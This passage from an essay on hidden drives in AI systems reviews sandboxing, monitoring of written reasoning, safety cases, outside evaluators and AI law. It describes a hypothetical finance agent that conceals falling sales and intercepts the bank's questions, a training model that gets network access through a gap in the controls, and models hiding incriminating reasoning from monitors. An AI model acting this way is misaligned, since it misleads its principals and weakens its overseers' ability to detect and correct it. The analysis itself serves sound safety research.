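The fourth premise is that a system with enough power and freedom would do serious harm by acting on a hidden drive. Such harm requires the drive, the ability to act on it and the opportunity, so builders who can't rule out the drive can still limit the system's abilities and opportunities. The Krell had presumably lived with their buried hatreds for a very long time before they built the machine that acted on those hatreds and killed them.

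### One drive, two jobs

Suppose a chatbot has a drive for approval. A bakery owner pastes in her monthly figures and asks whether they look healthy. The chatbot says they do and plays down a fall in sales. This might cost her money, but she still has the figures and can show them to an accountant.

Now suppose she gives the same model access to the company's books, bank account and email, and asks it to run the finances. She is pleased when the monthly report is good. When sales fall, the model pays suppliers late to make the cash balance look better, books next month's orders early, and answers the bank's questions before she sees them. It can do all this without wishing to hurt her, but by the time a supplier sues, the company may be unable to pay its debts.

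She could have let the agent prepare payments without sending them, or had the bank send its statements to someone else. Such limits work even against a drive nobody has identified, because an agent that can't send money can't do so whatever its motive. But the agent would save her much less time if she had to approve every invoice.

Long tasks also increase the danger. If a model had a one-in-10,000 chance of doing something unwanted at each step, it would do so in about 0.2% of 20-step tasks but about 86% of 20,000-step tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running work that failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not detected. OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

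The fourth premise is therefore true of some ordinary drives. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, seem mostly to have been trying to pass a test. The premise is not true of every drive, since a model that drifts into mysticism during long conversations would probably waste an agent's time without ruining anyone.

Withholding access is also difficult. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. In September, a model in training still got limited access through a gap in the network controls. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command, but someone has to notice a problem before giving that command.

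OpenAI relies most on sealed-off environments and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Once people use the model for real work, it needs more access, and the company relies more on alignment. A hidden drive therefore matters most during real use, when people have given up some of the protections that don't depend on knowing the model's drives.

### Whether to build what nobody can read

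Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. They argue that engineers made aircraft safer by studying crashes, but nobody could study a failure that left a machine in control. If there is no second attempt, not knowing what drives a system is reason enough not to build it. This argument is much stronger for a system that could take control than for a translation program, even though nobody fully understands either one.

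A ban would have to bind every country and company that could build such a system, or the less careful ones would take over the work. Brin thinks renunciation might work in a despotism, but doubts a free society would choose it without some awful trauma. But the events of 2026 have moved one developer, OpenAI, closer to the idea. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI can surpass people, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They would raise the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and they intend to keep building in the meantime.

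In his 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei would also allow AI development to continue, but he says understanding has to catch up. He set Anthropic the goal of being able to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. This approach is attractive because people would keep the benefits of AI while gaining a way to check it. But as of December 2026, tools that read a model's internal activity work best on aims that researchers planted, and nobody knows what share of the problems that arise naturally they catch. Without that figure, Anthropic could not show that it had reached the goal.

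Companies have not slowed down by anything close to the five to ten years that Amodei allowed when he bet on interpretability. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment.

Others would judge AI systems by their track record, as doctors judge medicines. Pharmacologists still disagree about exactly how paracetamol relieves pain, but trials and decades of use have shown which doses are safe. People also trust one another without examining each other's brains. A track record is a sensible standard for most everyday uses of a chatbot.

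A good record says less about rare disasters. If a model has a probability p of causing serious harm in each session, and sessions are independent, the chance of n sessions without harm is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fraction p of a model's sessions are harmful, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent test sessions is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after a million clean sessions, one can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful sessions is below about three in a million. If the model then handles 100 million sessions a day, that still allows up to about 300 harmful sessions daily. This may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a bad recipe, but not if the model controls a power station.

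Paracetamol is also the same molecule every year, whereas companies replace their models every few months, and each new model starts with little record. A model may also recognise when it is being tested, which a pill can't do. And a record earned in one job doesn't carry over to another, as OpenAI learned from its long-running model. Even medicines can prove harmful after years of use. Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib for about five years before withdrawing it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

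Brin proposes building many independent, roughly equal AI systems and rewarding them for exposing one another's misdeeds. He thinks ethical instruction has never restrained the worst humans, and that people limited the power of kings and monopolists by giving them rivals. People might keep some influence because competing systems would want them as allies. Brin admits this sounds "iffy", and asks whether anyone can think of another way for people to have leverage over minds much cleverer than their own.

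Using rival AI systems to check one another doesn't require anyone to understand them completely. A rival only has to detect what another system does and have a reason to object. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

But AI systems may cooperate rather than hold one another to account. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated, although most were copies of one model and hardly the rivals Brin has in mind. Models from different companies may not be very independent either, since they learn from much of the same writing. Brin also wants the systems to be transparent, because rivals can't hold one another to account for what they can't see. His remedy would therefore reduce the need to understand AI systems but not remove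 it.

### Reading what a model writes

Developers can use a second AI system to check a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, for signs of trouble. If the model writes that it intends to ignore a restriction, the second system can alert someone, even if nobody understands what the model's weights do.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning is useful only while that reasoning reflects what drives the behaviour. In a 2025 paper, Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several competing laboratories argued that the reasoning often does on hard tasks, because a model working through many steps needs somewhere to keep its intermediate results. On an easy task, it may not need to write anything down. A drive that works like a habit might never appear in the text. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper, and that it called such monitoring valuable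 but "fragile".

By September 2026, monitoring written reasoning had become less reliable for at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". Much of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so that evidence doesn't show that Astra does this without being told to.

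OpenAI also found that Astra was better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if monitors rely partly on written reasoning, a drop in flags is harder to interpret when the reasoning reveals less. As a hypothetical example, suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80, while Astra misbehaved 80 times and the monitor caught 40. Flags would fall by half, but misbehaviour by only a fifth. OpenAI's monitors also look at actions, but part of the drop in flags could still be due to Astra's less revealing reasoning.

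Some safety experts are more worried about Astra's successors than about Astra itself. Astra's looped design passes activity through the same layers more than once, so the model can do more work before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that they feared other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

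The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI advises against showing automated graders a model's written reasoning during training. This can help keep the reasoning informative, because training could otherwise reward reasoning that merely looks good, the danger Benson-Tilsen described.

OpenAI also monitors some of its models' internal activity directly. Help Net Security reports that classifiers inspect the activity behind each word or piece of a word and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that a likely serious violation is a false alarm, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the work. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. Like the probes described earlier, such classifiers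 can spot known kinds of trouble but don't explain a model's aims.

In an essay of 22 November, covered in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Pachocki asked developers to agree on how much monitoring must improve before models cross each new threshold of ability. Altman and Brockman's proposal makes this the main test for the first threshold. They would measure ability partly by perplexity, which comes from the pretraining penalty:

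perplexity = e^(average penalty per word or piece of a word)

An average penalty of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports Pachocki's admission that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. And since two models with the same perplexity can have different drives, perplexity could at most help developers decide when to look for drives more carefully.

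### Making the case before training

Aviation and nuclear power companies have long had to argue in writing that their systems are safe. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* recommends the same for AI. Such an argument, called a safety case, starts with a claim about a system in a particular setting, breaks that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each.

The baker could make a small safety case for her finance agent, claiming that it can't wrongly pay out more than $5,000 before somebody notices. Her evidence would be that the bank limits the agent to $1,000 a day and that an accountant who doesn't use the agent checks every payment within five days. This argument holds whatever drives the agent has. If the accountant goes on holiday, the baker can see at once which part has failed. But if she wants to remove the limit, she needs evidence about how the agent will behave, which depends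 on its drives.

Developers could once rely on a simpler argument, that their models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) accepted this argument for the models that existed when it began planning its work on safety cases, but expected more capable models to need different arguments. OpenAI has since put GPT-6 Astra in its Critical category for hacking ability, so a safety case for that model has to depend on safeguards or the model's good behaviour.

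On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The case would cover the model's alignment training, the environment that contains it, and the monitoring. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the fullest account of the procedure:

1. The training team writes the case.
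2. A member of another team writes a dissent that looks for holes and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. Training pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time, and the company pauses affected runs if a new discovery undermines the case.

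Auditors would get enough access to check the safety case, and OpenAI would publish its findings after investigating a serious incident. By 18 November, the company said it had introduced safety cases. As The Indian Express notes, the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, although OpenAI has separate safety reviews for later stages.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this would be a big improvement but doubts it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his concerns is the reliance on lists of risks. This is a serious problem for hidden drives, because a team can't list a drive nobody has thought of. He also wants an attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, since otherwise good containment could make a badly motivated model look harmless.

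OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft. Anthropic has written that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible, and that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. If the case relies on the system's good behaviour, that limit would depend on how often audits catch hidden drives, which is unknown. A case based on limiting the system's access is easier to defend.

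### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Under OpenAI's procedure, the people who write the case, dissent from it and approve it all work for the company. In September, Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and Altman supported giving independent evaluators access.

Working inside an AI company could help evaluators a great deal. They could search a model's training data, which was decisive in the auditing game, and rerun the model under changed conditions, which METR could not do after the Hugging Face attack. They could also compare versions of the model from before and after a suspicious change.

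A lot would depend on the terms. Evaluators may be reluctant to press an awkward question if the company decides what they may see and publish, and can end the arrangement at any time. They also cannot stop a training run unless someone gives them a veto. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. It could settle some of these terms, though its founders would be the companies it sets standards for.

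### What the law asks for

The main AI laws require tests, plans and records. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers must also document how they trained a model and what they designed it to optimise. This covers the training objective the developers chose, but the Act doesn't require them to explain what the network learned to pursue.

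California's law on frontier AI makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. OpenAI has written one governance framework to cover this law and another. The framework applies to models the company has released and to some internal uses where a model might get around oversight.

Illinois's SB 315 concerns outside audits. The value of any audit law depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test in its safety plan and acted on the results, without assessing whether the model has hidden drives. This would still be useful, because a company under competitive pressure may be tempted to skip its own tests. But people could easily mistake this audit of the company for an audit of the model.

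More rules may follow. Republic World reports that on 30 November Amodei called for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight. Lehane (2026) had already set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national rules based on capability in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Under such rules, the duties that apply depend on what a model can do, not on how well anyone understands it.

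Florida's attorney general has come closest to treating opacity itself as a fault. In September he asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its safeguards, arguing that OpenAI admits it provides a service "without fully knowing how it works". Taken alone, that argument would apply to every company that sells access to a large language model. Mowshowitz was unsure whether the case had merit.

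A law that required full understanding would amount to a ban, because no developer could comply. Lawmakers who don't want a ban could, for example, require developers to plant drives in test copies of each new model and publish how many their auditors found. The results would be better evidence about planted drives than natural ones, but they would give regulators some idea of how much to trust an audit that finds no hidden drives.
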